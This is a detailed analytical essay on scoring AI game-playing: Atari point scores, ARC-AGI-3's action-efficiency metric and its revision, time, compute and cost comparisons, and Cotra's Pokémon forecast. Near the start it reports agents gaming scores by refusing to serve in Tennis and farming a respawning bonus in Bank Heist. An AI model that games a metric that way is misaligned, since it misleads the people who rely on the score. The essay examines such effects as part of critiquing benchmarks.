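Points are a fair measure when better play reliably earns more of them and every player has the same amount of time. Atari's Tennis fails the first condition. A player who loses more points than they win gets a negative score, and the tester averaged −8.3. Toromanoff and colleagues report that agents learned not to serve, because playing usually cost them points. An agent that never starts the match stays at 0, and since random play scores −23.92, its human-normalised score is

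$$100 \times \frac{0 - (-23.92)}{-8.3 - (-23.92)} \approx 153$$

By the usual formula, this agent is well above human level at tennis without hitting a ball.

In other games, such as Atlantis and Enduro, a good agent never dies, so its score is roughly proportional to the time allowed. With a 30-minute limit, the best Atlantis agents all survive until the end and earn almost the same score, and the small differences between their scores mean little. Rainbow-IQN beat no world records with a five-minute limit, one with a 30-minute limit and four when play could continue for up to 100 hours.

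An agent can also collect points without getting any further in the game. In Bank Heist, the agent found a bonus that reappeared whenever it changed level, and collected it over and over. Technical faults can make a score too low. In Asterix, the emulator resets the score at a million, so a very good player can end up with a lower recorded score than a weaker one.

A score with a fixed maximum avoids some of these problems. The research organisation Epoch AI runs a benchmark based on the card game Earthborne Rangers, in which a system's score is the share of 21 objectives it achieves. The charts mark the average and best human results for comparison. When Epoch AI had models play the game 30 times and encouraged them to take notes, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stayed far below the expert's 20 objectives and did not improve with practice. However, a benchmark with a maximum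 score can saturate.

Pokémon has no overall score, so an organiser who wanted to use points would have to invent one. Experience points would be a poor choice because the player's creatures earn them in almost every fight, so someone who spent all day beating weak opponents near the first town could outscore someone halfway through the game. Badges are harder to collect without making progress, and their number is fixed. But there are only eight, so a player who has just won the third badge gets the same score as one who is about to win the fourth, even if several hours of play separate them.

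## Scoring by actions used: ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 scores an AI system by comparing the number of actions it uses to complete each level of an unfamiliar game with the number people used. Unlike a points total or a badge count, this score reflects how much play the system needed to make progress. ARC Prize calls it *Relative Human Action Efficiency*, or RHAE (pronounced "ray").

### How the games work

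The games are turn-based puzzles. Depending on the game, a player can press up to five keys, undo the last move, or click on a cell of the grid. There are no instructions on what the keys do or what counts as winning. AI models are told only that they are playing a game, that their goal is to win, and how the software will use their replies. ARC Prize describes the task in the game vc33, for example, as changing the volume of objects until they reach set heights, but a player has to work this out by trying things.

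Each game has at least six levels, and a player has to complete each one to reach the next. The first level is a tutorial, which random key presses sometimes solve. In the game ls20, the chance of this is 1 in 355. Later levels combine what the player has learned so far. To make sure nobody could pass the later levels by luck, the developers ran programs that pressed keys at random for up to a million turns.

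The developers also checked that the games differ from each other. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined. ARC Prize reserves 55 of the private games for its annual competition. The official scores of commercial models come from the other 55, so each game is worth about 1.8 percentage points.

### Why the designers count actions

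ARC Prize defines intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills, which could mean using little data, time or computation, or taking few risks. *ARC-AGI-3* combines all of these into one number, the count of actions, and calls this an opinionated choice. People and computers use very different amounts of energy and time, but their action counts can be compared because both have to press a key to move a piece.

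The action count includes both exploring to find out how the game works and then carrying out a plan. If someone who already knows a level needs 12 actions and a newcomer needs 40, the newcomer used roughly 28 actions to find out what to do. ARC Prize estimates the number of actions used for learning by comparing the shortest known solution with the best first-run play.

Counting actions also distinguishes understanding from trial and error. In a 2025 preview competition, the winning program used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the picture, and the runner-up built a map of the game states it had visited. Both searched as many possibilities as they could to find a winning sequence. If ARC Prize scored only completion, a program that found the exit this way after thousands of moves would get the same credit as a person who worked out the rule in 30.

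The score ignores thinking time, so a system that spends an hour simulating the game before each move gets the same score as one that makes the same moves immediately. It also counts every action equally, so a harmless step to look around a corner counts as much as one that loses a life.

The formula is based on *Success weighted by Path Length*, a robotics measure that gives a robot more credit the closer its route to the destination is to the shortest possible one. RHAE uses human performance as the baseline instead, and penalises inefficiency more heavily.

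### From actions to a score

The calculation starts with a single level. Let *h* be the human baseline, which is the median number of actions among the people who completed the level, and let *a* be the number of actions the AI system used. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, the score for a completed level is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

and the score for an uncompleted level is zero. With a human baseline of 10 actions, a system that also uses 10 scores 100%. If it uses 20 it scores 25%, and if it uses 100 it scores 1%.

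The maximum of 1.15, or 115%, keeps one lucky level from dominating the result. Suppose people need 20 actions and the system finds an exploit that takes two. The ratio is 10, so without the cap the squared score would be 10,000%. With the cap, the system gets 115%, the same score it would get for using about 7% fewer actions than the baseline.

ARC Prize scores each level separately because levels differ in length. In vc33, level 6 takes about 50 actions and level 1 fewer than five. If the formula used the total actions for the whole game, using 10% more actions on level 6 would add as many actions to the total as all of level 1 takes.

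The next stage combines the levels into a game score. Each level has a weight equal to its number, so level 5 counts five times as much as level 1. For a game with *n* levels, of which the system completes the first *k*, the score is

$$E = \min\left(\frac{1+2+\dots+k}{1+2+\dots+n},\ \frac{1S_1+2S_2+\dots+kS_k}{1+2+\dots+n}\right)$$

The second fraction is the weighted average. The first limits the score based on the levels completed, so a system can't make up for unfinished levels by using very few actions on the easy ones. If a system scores 115% on the first four of five levels and fails the last, its weighted average is 76.7%, but the limit reduces its score to 10/15, or 66.7%.

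The total score is the plain average over all games. A system that scores 60% in one game and zero in another averages 30%.

### A five-level example

*ARC-AGI-3* uses a five-level game to explain the weights, although the real games are longer. The table applies the formula to invented action counts for an AI system that matches the human baseline on levels 1 and 3, takes twice as many actions on levels 2 and 4, and fails level 5.

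| Level and weight | Human baseline | AI actions | Ratio | Ratio squared | Squared ratio × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 15 | 15 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 5 | 40 | Not completed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | | | 5.5 |

The weights add up to 15, so the game score is

$$\frac{5.5}{15} \approx 36.7\%$$

The limit for completing four levels is 66.7%, so it has no effect here.

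The system completed 80% of the levels. Weighting each level by its number and ignoring efficiency would give it a score of 66.7%. Including efficiency without squaring it would give 46.7%, and squaring efficiency gives 36.7%. Failing level 5 lowers the score by 33.3 percentage points, and slow play lowers it by 20 points on level 4 and 10 on level 2.

Very different performances can also receive the same score. A system that completes only the first two of five levels, using as many actions as people do, scores 3/15, or 20%. A system that completes all five but uses about 2.24 times as many actions as people do on each level also scores 20%. Reports should therefore give the number of levels completed next to the score.

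### The cap in the printed formula

The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* differs slightly from the one above. It applies the cap to the ratio and then squares the result:

$$S = \left(\min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)\right)^2$$

This would allow a level score of 1.15², or 132.25%. But the same paper's prose and the current documentation both give a maximum of 115%, and ARC Prize (2026), in the release notes for its scoring software, describes an increase in the "per-level score cap" from 100% to 115%. This suggests that the software squares first and then caps, and that the printed formula is a mistake, though only the code could confirm this.

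The difference affects only systems that use fewer actions than people on some levels and more on others. Suppose a system uses few enough actions to reach the cap on the first four levels of a five-level game. With a cap of 115%, it can use about 20% more actions than the baseline on the last level and still score 100% for the game. Under the printed formula, it could use about 68% more than the baseline.

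### The revision of April 2026

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that at launch in March 2026, the human baseline for each level was the second-best result among the ten or so people who tried the game, and level scores were capped at 100%. The baseline changed to the median and the cap rose to 115% on 14 April, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026).

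ARC Prize gave two reasons, both based on nearly a million results that people had submitted for the public games. First, in at least one level, players had to make an early choice without enough information, and a wrong guess made the lowest action count impossible, so a baseline set by the second-best player partly measured luck. Second, under the old cap, someone who easily beat the baseline on every level but one would still score below 100%, because the good levels could not compensate for the weak one.

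ARC Prize calls the new baseline the *upper median* because it takes the higher of the two middle action counts when the number of finishers is even. If five people complete a level in 40, 55, 70, 110 and 190 actions, the baseline moves from 55 to 70. A system that uses 100 actions now scores 49% on that level instead of 30%.

When only two or three people finish a level, however, the upper median is still the second-best result. In five of the 25 public games, only two or three people reached the end, so the change made no difference to the baseline for the last level. This is most likely to happen on the hardest levels, which have the largest weights.

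ARC Prize reports that the two changes together raised scores by about half a percentage point for both people and AI systems. The leading models scored so low in March that even a large relative increase would have been hard to see. For example, Claude Opus 4.6's score doubled from 0.25% in The Decoder's launch report to 0.50% in the revised paper, which moved it from third to first among the four models tested. GPT-5.4 fell from 0.26% to 0.20%. The new rules cannot lower the score of an unchanged run, so rounding or a repeated test must explain the drop.

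### Does squaring exaggerate the gap?

Critics of the benchmark say that squaring makes AI systems look much further behind than they are. A system that needs twice as many actions as a person is half as efficient but gets a quarter of the credit. ARC Prize replies that an unsquared score would be too generous to inefficient play. Half credit for twice as many actions would make it harder to distinguish a system that is nearly as efficient as people from one that is clearly worse.

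Squaring is a reasonable design choice, but it can change which of two systems scores higher. Suppose two systems complete two levels, which for simplicity have equal weight. The first system uses as many actions as people on one level and four times as many on the other. The second uses one and a half times as many as people on both. Without squaring, the first system scores 63% and the second 67%. Squaring lowers these scores to 53% and 44%, which puts the first system ahead. Squaring therefore favours a system that plays some levels very well over one that is slightly inefficient on every level, which is odd for a benchmark meant to measure general ability.

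The models of March 2026 scored below 1% at launch mainly because they failed nearly all the levels that carried much weight, not because the efficiency ratio is squared. ARC Prize stops a system that has used five times the human baseline on a level, so any level it completes has a ratio of at least 0.2. Removing the square can therefore multiply the total by at most five, which would have given Opus 4.6 at most 2.5% instead of 0.50%. Even with full credit for every completed level, however slow, it would have scored at most 12.5%.

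### A baseline made of finishers

Another criticism is that the baseline for a level leaves out everyone who gave up before finishing it, which is the completer bias discussed earlier. Only 42% of plays of the public games reached the end.

ARC Prize's documentation describes the upper median as "typical proficient human performance". It adds that at least two people solved each game, and usually five or more did, which answers the objection that the games are too hard for ordinary people. But the word "proficient" more or less implies that the baseline is not typical of everyone who tried the games, and it isn't.

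The limit for levels completed can be used to estimate how an ordinary participant would score. ARC Prize's published results show how far the median player got in 24 of the 25 public games. In su15, for instance, the median player completed three of the nine levels, so their score could not exceed 6/45, or 13%, however few actions they used. Averaged over the 24 games, the limit for the median player is about 66%. The actual score would be lower if the median player used more actions than the baseline on some of the levels they completed.

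A score of 66% on these games could therefore match or exceed the median participant's, although it looks like two thirds of human level. The private games are harder for people too, so the equivalent score there may be even lower. A threshold of 100% is too high for a forecast about a typical person.

### The cut-off at five times the baseline

Some critics also consider it unfair to stop a system at five times the human baseline, since people in the study had no limit on their actions. ARC Prize introduced the cut-off to control the cost of testing and says it has a negligible effect on scores. A system that completed a level just after the cut-off would have earned less than 4% for that level.

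That is correct for the level where the system stops, but the system also loses the chance to play the levels after it. Suppose a system takes six times as many actions as people on level 1 of a five-level game because it is slow to work out the controls. It would then match them on the other four levels. Without the cut-off, its game score would be

$$\frac{1 \times \left(\frac{1}{6}\right)^2 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5}{15} \approx 93.5\%$$

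With the cut-off, it is zero. A learner that explores thoroughly would probably start slowly and then play well, so ARC Prize's argument covers only part of the possible loss. It is unclear how often this happens. Running a few games without the cut-off would show whether systems that run out of actions usually recover or stay stuck, and would cost much less than running the whole benchmark that way.

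### GPT-6 Astra uses fewer actions than people

In September 2026, ARC Prize reported that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. These figures are for the model's highest reasoning setting with the Provider Adapter harness, which lets it keep its hidden reasoning between turns.

ARC Prize's method of calculating the baseline strengthens this finding, because including the people who gave up would only have made the human group look slower. A system that beats the median finisher therefore also beats the median participant. But the comparison does not show that Astra is more efficient than the best people. In the earlier example with five finishers, the median was 70 actions and the fastest person used 40, so a system that used 50 would beat the baseline by 20 actions but still come second to the fastest person.

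The cap in RHAE also removes most of Astra's advantage from its score. If the baseline is 100 actions and a system uses 48, squaring the ratio gives about 434%, but the cap reduces this to 115%. A system that used 93 actions would get the same score. The benchmark can show that a system has reached the human baseline on nearly every level, but beyond that point only the raw action counts can distinguish systems. The changelog lists no scoring change after April that affects this. In late October, EconoTimes (2026) still reported the same best scores for Astra from the two harnesses.

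Before the launch, ARC Prize expected that AI systems able to solve the games would still use more actions than people, because they would need far more exploration. That is still true of programs that search by brute force, but the leading models show what ARC Prize calls a "binary-like pattern", in which a model either fails to understand a game or understands it and plays about as efficiently as people do. Results from July 2026 fit this pattern. Claude Opus 5 scored only 30.2% overall, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that it solved five games no model had solved before, four of them at or above human level.

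If the pattern holds, completion alone would rank the leading models much as RHAE does. But ARC Prize argues that without the action counts, nobody would know how efficiently Astra had learned to solve the games. Both can be true, because a measure may add little to a ranking and still show that people's predictions were wrong.

Astra's notes suggest that it saved actions by predicting the results of moves from written rules instead of using actions to find out. It wrote down objects, coordinates and rules in its own shorthand, then listed several moves in order before making them. In one note from the game s5i5, it planned to extend one mechanism to a length of three, retract another to two, and then shorten the first to one.

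A low action count can also come from knowing the type of puzzle in advance. On Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one game, which used common mechanics, before making its first move. On another game, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Measured by actions, the first result would look like extremely fast learning, but the model can't have learned those rules by playing the game.

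## Comparing time, computation and money

Two players can reach the same result using very different amounts of time, computation and money, and their ranking depends on what the judge measures. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra beats the human baseline on RHAE, which counts only actions, but its runs cost many times what ARC Prize paid people to play. A system can also be slow without doing much computation, or cheap to use because someone else has already paid for its training.

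### Clock time

Ying and colleagues found that models in AI GameStore took 12 to 18 times as long as people (15 to 20 times in other passages of the paper). The extra time passed during the pauses after each second of play, so the models took about 12 to 18 seconds of real time for each second of play. The ratio doesn't measure how long the models needed to reach a person's score, which they rarely reached.

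Ying and colleagues attribute the delay to a few minutes of thinking plus, typically, a few seconds' wait for a response to each request. At one request per second, a five-second wait would add ten minutes to a two-minute game, even if the model chose its moves instantly. Requesting moves every two seconds would halve that waiting time without changing the model.

Response speed also depends on what the customer pays. Developers charge by the *token*, a short piece of text, often a word or part of one (models also process images as tokens). According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, customers can run that model up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the usual price per token. Paying for this speed shortens the run but doesn't make the model a better player.

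The harness can have an even larger effect. ARC Prize compared two harnesses for Astra, using the same reasoning setting, on the games Astra solved with both. Runs with the Provider Adapter, which keeps the model's earlier reasoning, were about 3.66 times as fast and used 49% fewer tokens. Without that reasoning, the model has to work things out again, which takes time.

Ying and colleagues argue that a system with human-level general intelligence should perceive, think and act within a strict time budget, as people do. That standard is reasonable for an action game but less useful for Pokémon, where counting days instead of hours of play can change the result. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with "Operation Zombie Phoenix"* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro finished Pokémon Crystal in 17 days. A child who played for an hour a day would need a month to finish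 a 30-hour game, so the model would take fewer days. But if the model played around the clock, it spent 408 hours, almost 14 times as long as the child.

### Computation during the game

In her August post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra prefers to compare players by the computation each needs to reach the same performance. The usual unit is the *FLOP*, or floating point operation, which is a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. She estimates that a ten-year-old's brain performs about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, and that a frontier model uses perhaps 4 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP per token. She concludes that Claude seems significantly more efficient than the child at learning Pokémon.

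Her two figures are in different units, so comparing them requires a number of seconds for the child and a number of tokens for the model. She says that Fable 5 finished FireRed in about 50 hours but doesn't give a token count, and qingze found that Anthropic had not published one. It is still possible to calculate how many tokens the model could use before it needed more computation than the child. Suppose the child finishes the game in 30 hours, which is an assumption because nobody has measured it. The child's brain then performs

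$$30 \times 3{,}600 \times 10^{15} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{20}\ \text{FLOP}$$

and the break-even point for the model is

$$\frac{1.08 \times 10^{20}}{4 \times 10^{11}} = 270\ \text{million tokens}$$

A model that finishes with fewer tokens has used less computation than the child.

The estimate for the brain is the most uncertain number in this calculation. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods, one of which estimates the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its abilities. Carlsmith finds answers between 10<sup>13</sup> and 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second plausible. He thinks 10<sup>15</sup> is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and that more than 10<sup>21</sup> is unlikely to be required (below 10%).

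*Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* argues for a figure near the lower end. It estimates that 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>14</sup> signals pass through the brain's synapses each second, and calls 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second a very conservative upper bound. A commenter accepted the number of signals but objected that conventional processors run neural circuits very differently from the brain.

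| Brain estimate (FLOP per second) | 30 hours of play (FLOP) | Break-even (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>13</sup> | 1.1 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 2.7 million |
| 10<sup>14</sup> | 1.1 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 27 million |
| 10<sup>15</sup> | 1.1 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 270 million |
| 10<sup>17</sup> | 1.1 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 27 billion |

The highest break-even point is 10,000 times the lowest. Compared with this, it hardly matters whether the child takes 20 hours or 40.

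Carlsmith also estimates a slightly different quantity from Cotra. He asks how powerful a computer would have to be to match the brain's performance if it had the right software, which may be very hard to create. He does not assume that the brain performs anything like FLOPs, and he warns that his best guess is not the one figure "equivalent" to the brain. If better software could do the same work with less computation, the child's total and the break-even point would both fall.

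### Which tokens count

Gemini 3 Pro used 1.88 billion tokens to finish Crystal, according to Quantum Zeitgeist. This is about seven times the break-even point for a brain at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, so by Cotra's method the child would be more efficient. The model would be more efficient only if the brain ran at more than about 7 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, which is still within Carlsmith's range. Crystal is a different game from FireRed, and a child might need more than 30 hours to finish it.

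But a raw token count can greatly overstate the computation. On each turn, the harness resends the model's recent history. The developer's servers can *cache* this material, storing the results of processing it so that they don't have to repeat most of the arithmetic. In a typical turn of qingze's FireRed run, the model received about 1,071 new tokens and 18,683 cached ones, so about 95% of the input was cached.

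If the same share applied to Gemini's run, only about 100 million of its tokens would be new. That is well below 270 million, which would make the model more efficient than the child. The true figure would be somewhat higher, because the model still has to refer back to the cached material as it processes each new token. Even so, the same run can fall on either side of the break-even point depending on how tokens are counted.

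Cotra's conclusion about Claude may therefore be right, but the published numbers don't establish it. The method is more useful for comparing two AI models, because that comparison doesn't depend on an uncertain estimate for the brain. Gemini 2.5 Pro had only four badges when Gemini 3 Pro finished. According to a projection cited by Quantum Zeitgeist, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have needed more than 15 billion tokens to complete the game, about eight times as many as Gemini 3 Pro used.

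### Learning before the game

The break-even calculation starts when the player turns the game on. By then, the child has had ten years to learn how to see, read and plan, and the model has been through training. If the child's brain runs at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, day and night, ten years come to

$$10 \times 3.15 \times 10^{7} \times 10^{15} \approx 3 \times 10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}$$

The child's ten-year total is about 3,000 times the computation in 30 hours of play, but far less than it takes to train a large model. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, which is about 120 times the child's total. The gap nearly disappears if the brain runs at 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second, the top of Carlsmith's range, because ten years would then come to about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

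The argument for counting training is that the model did much of its learning then. In qingze's run, Fable 5 knew about an errand before it came up in the game. A calculation that starts with the first screenshot leaves out the training that gave the model this knowledge, which makes it appear to learn quickly. Machine learning also uses most of its computation per task in training. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that needs about 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10<sup>19</sup> to train, a billion times as much.

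The argument against counting all of the training computation toward Pokémon is that the same training also lets the model help people with code or letters. Counting all of it toward one game would make the model look absurdly inefficient. If a million tasks of similar size shared Llama's training equally, each would account for 3.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, about a third of what the child's brain performs during the game. With only a thousand tasks, each share would be 1,000 times as large. The answer therefore depends on how much other work the model does, which is unrelated to how it plays.

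The child's ten years also served many purposes, but every new ten-year-old needs another 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, while a second copy of the model needs no further training. By this count, 120 ten-year-olds have used as much computation growing up as Meta used to train Llama, and Meta can run far more than 120 copies. It is also unclear how far back to count on the human side, because evolution shaped the child's brain before birth, and someone who counts the model's training could argue that evolution should count too.

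Leaving out earlier learning suits Cotra's purpose, because she wants to know how much an agent can learn while it plays, but only if the game is new to both players. If the game is famous, the model learned some of what it seems to learn during play in training, which her measure doesn't count. Someone who wants to know how much computation it takes to produce a capable player from nothing should include training and report how many uses share that training.

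### Money

ARC Prize reports that Astra's best run on ARC-AGI-3 scored 99.9% and cost $18,817. If that cost covers one play of each of the 55 semi-private games, the average is about $342 a game. The table compares this average with three ways of pricing a person's play.

| Amount per game | What it covers | What it is useful for |
|---|---|---|
| $342 | Astra's 99.9% run, divided by 55 games | Deciding whether to pay for the model's play at the prices of September 2026 |
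| $12.78 | A person's pay per attempt, before bonuses | Budgeting another study of human players |
| About $35 to $60 | A person's pay per game solved, including the bonus | Comparing the price of a solved game |
| $0.00067 | The brain's energy use per attempt, priced as electricity | Comparing energy use, if the model's is also known |

ARC Prize gets $12.78 by dividing a session fee of $115 by nine attempted games. Comparing this with $342 understates the relative cost of people, because Astra solved almost every game and people often failed. In ARC Prize's results for the public games, people solved 42% of the games they tried. At that rate, each solved game costs about $30 in fees plus the $5 bonus, or about $35.

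The higher figure of $60 uses the $140 that some participants received and about six attempts per person rather than nine, since *ARC-AGI-3* reports 2,893 recorded attempts by 486 participants. Astra therefore cost roughly six to ten times as much as a person per game solved. The ratio would be smaller if people fail more often on the semi-private games, which are harder than the public ones.

Neither figure in this comparison is a complete measure of cost. The fees exclude the testing centre and its staff, and they had to be high enough to bring people there. Astra's price is what OpenAI charges, which may be more or less than it costs to run the model.

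ARC Prize suggests that the brain's energy use is a closer comparison with AI than the fee paid to participants, since most of the fee pays for their time and willingness to take part. It assumes that the brain uses 20 watts and that electricity costs $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, so a 90-minute session costs 0.6 cents, or 0.067 cents a game. Astra's price of $342 a game is about 500,000 times as much, but this ratio compares a retail price with the cost of energy alone. A like-for-like comparison would use the electricity consumed by Astra's servers, which ARC Prize does not give.

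A higher price doesn't necessarily mean more reasoning or a better score. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% for $26,098 at its highest reasoning setting and 35.2% for $49,791 with reasoning turned off. The highest setting was also the cheapest with the Provider Adapter, at $17,332. This is probably because a model that reasons more before each move makes fewer wasted moves, and every move requires another paid request. A budget limit could therefore favour the system that reasons longest.

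Tokens don't convert simply into money either. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens of new input, $0.20 per million read from the cache and $40 per million of output. At these prices, the input for a typical turn in qingze's run would cost about 1.2 cents with caching and 15.8 cents without it, ignoring any extra charge for cache storage.

*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification to Solve ARC-AGI-3?* (2026) ran models on the public games through a ChatGPT subscription and used the token counts to project the cost at developer prices. The observed cost was about five times the projection because the share of tokens read from the cache was different.

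A forecast with a budget needs to state whose prices it uses and from what date. Under the human-pay rule in Cotra's January post on Planned Obsolescence, Astra would be far over budget on ARC-AGI-3 despite using fewer actions than people. Lower prices could change that result without any improvement in play. Anthropic, for example, charges 20% less per token for Fable 5.2 than it did for Fable 5.1.

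## Judging the forecast about Pokémon and a ten-year-old

In August 2026, more than four months before the deadline, Cotra judged that her Pokémon forecast had come true. AI systems had finished Pokémon games by then, but nobody had measured how well a typical ten-year-old plays them, so her verdict is partly a judgement call.

### The record of completed runs

| Model and game | Finished | Harness | Reported length |
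|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Blue | May 2025 | Map, route planning and a helper for boulder puzzles | About 813 hours, then 406.5 hours in a second run, according to Google |
| GPT-5, Red | 2025 | Different from Claude's | 6,470 steps |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Red | May 2026 | Claude Plays Pokémon | About 112,000 steps, according to Cotra |
| Claude Fable 5, FireRed | June 2026 | Screenshots only | About 50 hours, according to Cotra |

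The table can't show which model played fastest, because two of the lengths are in hours and the other two are in steps of different sizes.

The Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 runs had already happened when Cotra wrote her forecast in January. They didn't count because the forecast limited the harness, so it was mainly about whether a model could do as much with less help. The developer of the Gemini project later removed the map, the route planning and the puzzle helper. According to people who followed the Claude livestream, Gemini finished Blue again in about March 2026 with a harness comparable to Claude's, although Gemini could still write its own programs to find routes. If that harness was no more helpful than Claude's, an AI system met Cotra's conditions two months before Opus 4.7 did, but there is little public documentation of the run.

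Anthropic announced the FireRed run when it launched Fable 5. The company says the model played from raw screenshots, with no maps, navigation aids or extra information about the game's state. The announcement includes a time-lapse video but doesn't give the number of hours, steps, tokens or attempts, or the cost. The 50-hour figure comes from Cotra's August post.

Cotra's figure of 112,000 steps for Opus 4.7 may be a mistake. An account by followers of the livestream gives the same number for the months that Opus 4.5 spent in one dungeon, the Cinnabar Mansion. Cotra writes that Opus 4.7's run also took "multiple months". The match could be a coincidence, but more likely Cotra, or one of the AI models that helped her with the scoring, attached the dungeon's figure to the wrong run. The mistake would not affect her verdict, because she doesn't use the step count to compare Claude with a child.

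### Cotra's reasons

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra gives three reasons for her verdict. Claude models had finished two Pokémon games. Fable 5's time on FireRed did not seem "very far off" from what a typical ten-year-old would need. Because a child's brain performs far more computation per second, Claude also seemed to have learned the game more efficiently.

The first reason is solid, but a player can finish a game without playing it as well as a child. The second leaves open whether Fable 5 was somewhat slower than the child, whereas the forecast requires play "at least as well". The third would therefore have to show that Fable 5 played that well, but it is about efficient learning. A player can learn efficiently and still play worse than a child who has used more computation.

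### What the evidence settles

The clause about the game is settled because Red and FireRed are both Pokémon games, so nobody has to decide whether some other game is similarly difficult. The clause also lets an AI system succeed on whichever Pokémon game suits it best. In qingze's tests, Fable 5 reached the first badge in FireRed but never got past the first road in Crystal. A typical child would surely get past that road, but the failure doesn't count against the forecast.

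Only Anthropic can confirm whether a model complied with the ban on special fine-tuning. In the launch announcement, Anthropic states that it did not explicitly train its models for a test about virus design, but it makes no such statement about Pokémon. qingze could not tell from the logs whether Fable 5 knew FireRed so well because the internet is full of guides or because Anthropic had trained it on the game. One follower of the livestream plausibly doubted that Opus 4.7 had special training, since Anthropic could have done this much earlier and the model had improved only gradually. Training on walkthroughs doesn't break the rule, because the Pokémon forecast, unlike the one about Slay the Spire 2, doesn't exclude models that trained on guides.

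Fable 5's run meets the harness clause if Anthropic's description is accurate, since plain screenshots give less help than any version of Claude Plays Pokémon. qingze's run supports that description, because the model reached the first badge in 1,785 turns with a similarly simple harness. Opus 4.7's run is more debatable because it used the Claude Plays Pokémon harness with zoom and screenshot-storage tools that Hershey had added for that model. A judge who took the January version as the limit could exclude it, but this doesn't matter if the FireRed run counts.

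### The typical ten-year-old

A study that measured what share of ten-year-olds finish a Pokémon game could settle the question, even without their times. If fewer than half of the children who start the game finish it, a model that finishes has got further than the typical child, however long it took.

If most children finish, their speed also matters. Suppose 80% finish, and half of all the children who started finish within 35 hours. Fable 5 would then be slower than the typical child. It might still play as well by another measure, such as battles lost, but the forecast doesn't specify one.

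Individual runs provide evidence for both sides. After losing to its rival in the final battle, Opus 4.7 bought healing items before trying again, as a sensible child would. But in Victory Road, it took nearly a day to work out that it should keep pushing a boulder to the left, even though its notes listed a switch on that side. In qingze's run, Fable 5 saved its last Poké Ball instead of using it on a second Pikachu, but it also took detours that qingze thought a child would avoid.

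A newer result suggests that speed may no longer be a problem, at least early in the game. In tests by Fujinuma and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 reached the first badge of Pokémon Blue in about 45 minutes at the Game Boy's rate of roughly 60 frames a second. The average human player in the PokéAgent Challenge took 82 minutes to reach the first badge of Pokémon Emerald. The comparison is rough because the games differ, and it covers only the opening. Claude models have lost weeks in places that come much later.

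It is also unclear how reliably Fable 5 can finish FireRed, because Anthropic describes only one successful run and doesn't say how many others it tried. A fair comparison would set the model's typical run against the typical child's.

### Human pay or computation

Cotra's two posts on Planned Obsolescence also account for cost differently. The January post measures it by human pay and the August post by computation. Anthropic hasn't published the figures needed to apply either rule to the FireRed run.

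qingze's replication provides rough substitutes. Its 2,000 turns took 6 hours 45 minutes and cost $73.50, or about 3.7 cents a turn. The table shows how many typical turns, with 1,071 new tokens and 18,683 cached ones each, a model could take before it exceeded each limit. It assumes, as before, that the child needs 30 hours and has a brain that performs 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, and it sets the child's pay at $20 an hour.

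| Rule | Limit | Turns within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Human pay | $600 | About 16,300 |
| Computation, counting only new tokens | 270 million tokens | About 250,000 |
| Computation, counting cached tokens in full | 270 million tokens | About 13,700 |

The two token limits leave out the model's replies, which would lower them somewhat.

If Anthropic's run went at the same pace as qingze's, and the 50 hours are real time, it took

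$$\frac{50}{6.75} \times 2{,}000 \approx 14{,}800\ \text{turns}$$

and cost about $540. It would then be just within the budget based on human pay. It would also use much less computation than the child if only new tokens count, and slightly more if cached tokens count in full. Because of caching, counting only new tokens is closer to the truth.

But Cotra calls the 50 hours "gameplay", which could mean time on the game's clock. If the harness paused the game while the model generated its output, the run could have taken far longer in real time and used many more turns. qingze expects a full game to need tens of thousands of turns and cost a low four-figure sum. Such a run would exceed the pay limit but could still be well within the computation limit for new tokens.

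qingze's estimate is uncertain too. It assumes that a person needs 25 hours to finish the game, and that the game's clock advanced by 19 minutes in 2,000 turns. These figures actually give about 158,000 turns and $5,800, which is more than qingze's own summary. The 19 minutes are also hard to believe, because the model would have had to press nearly six buttons a second, even with all the battles and dialogue.

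Cotra's verdict therefore probably holds when computation is compared, unless the brain needs much less than 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second. Under the human-pay rule, it may or may not hold. The most useful missing information is the number of tokens Fable 5 used, divided into new input, cached input and output. Anyone could then calculate the cost from Anthropic's price list and compare it with the child's pay. They could also work out how much computation the model used, though the estimate for the child's brain would remain uncertain.

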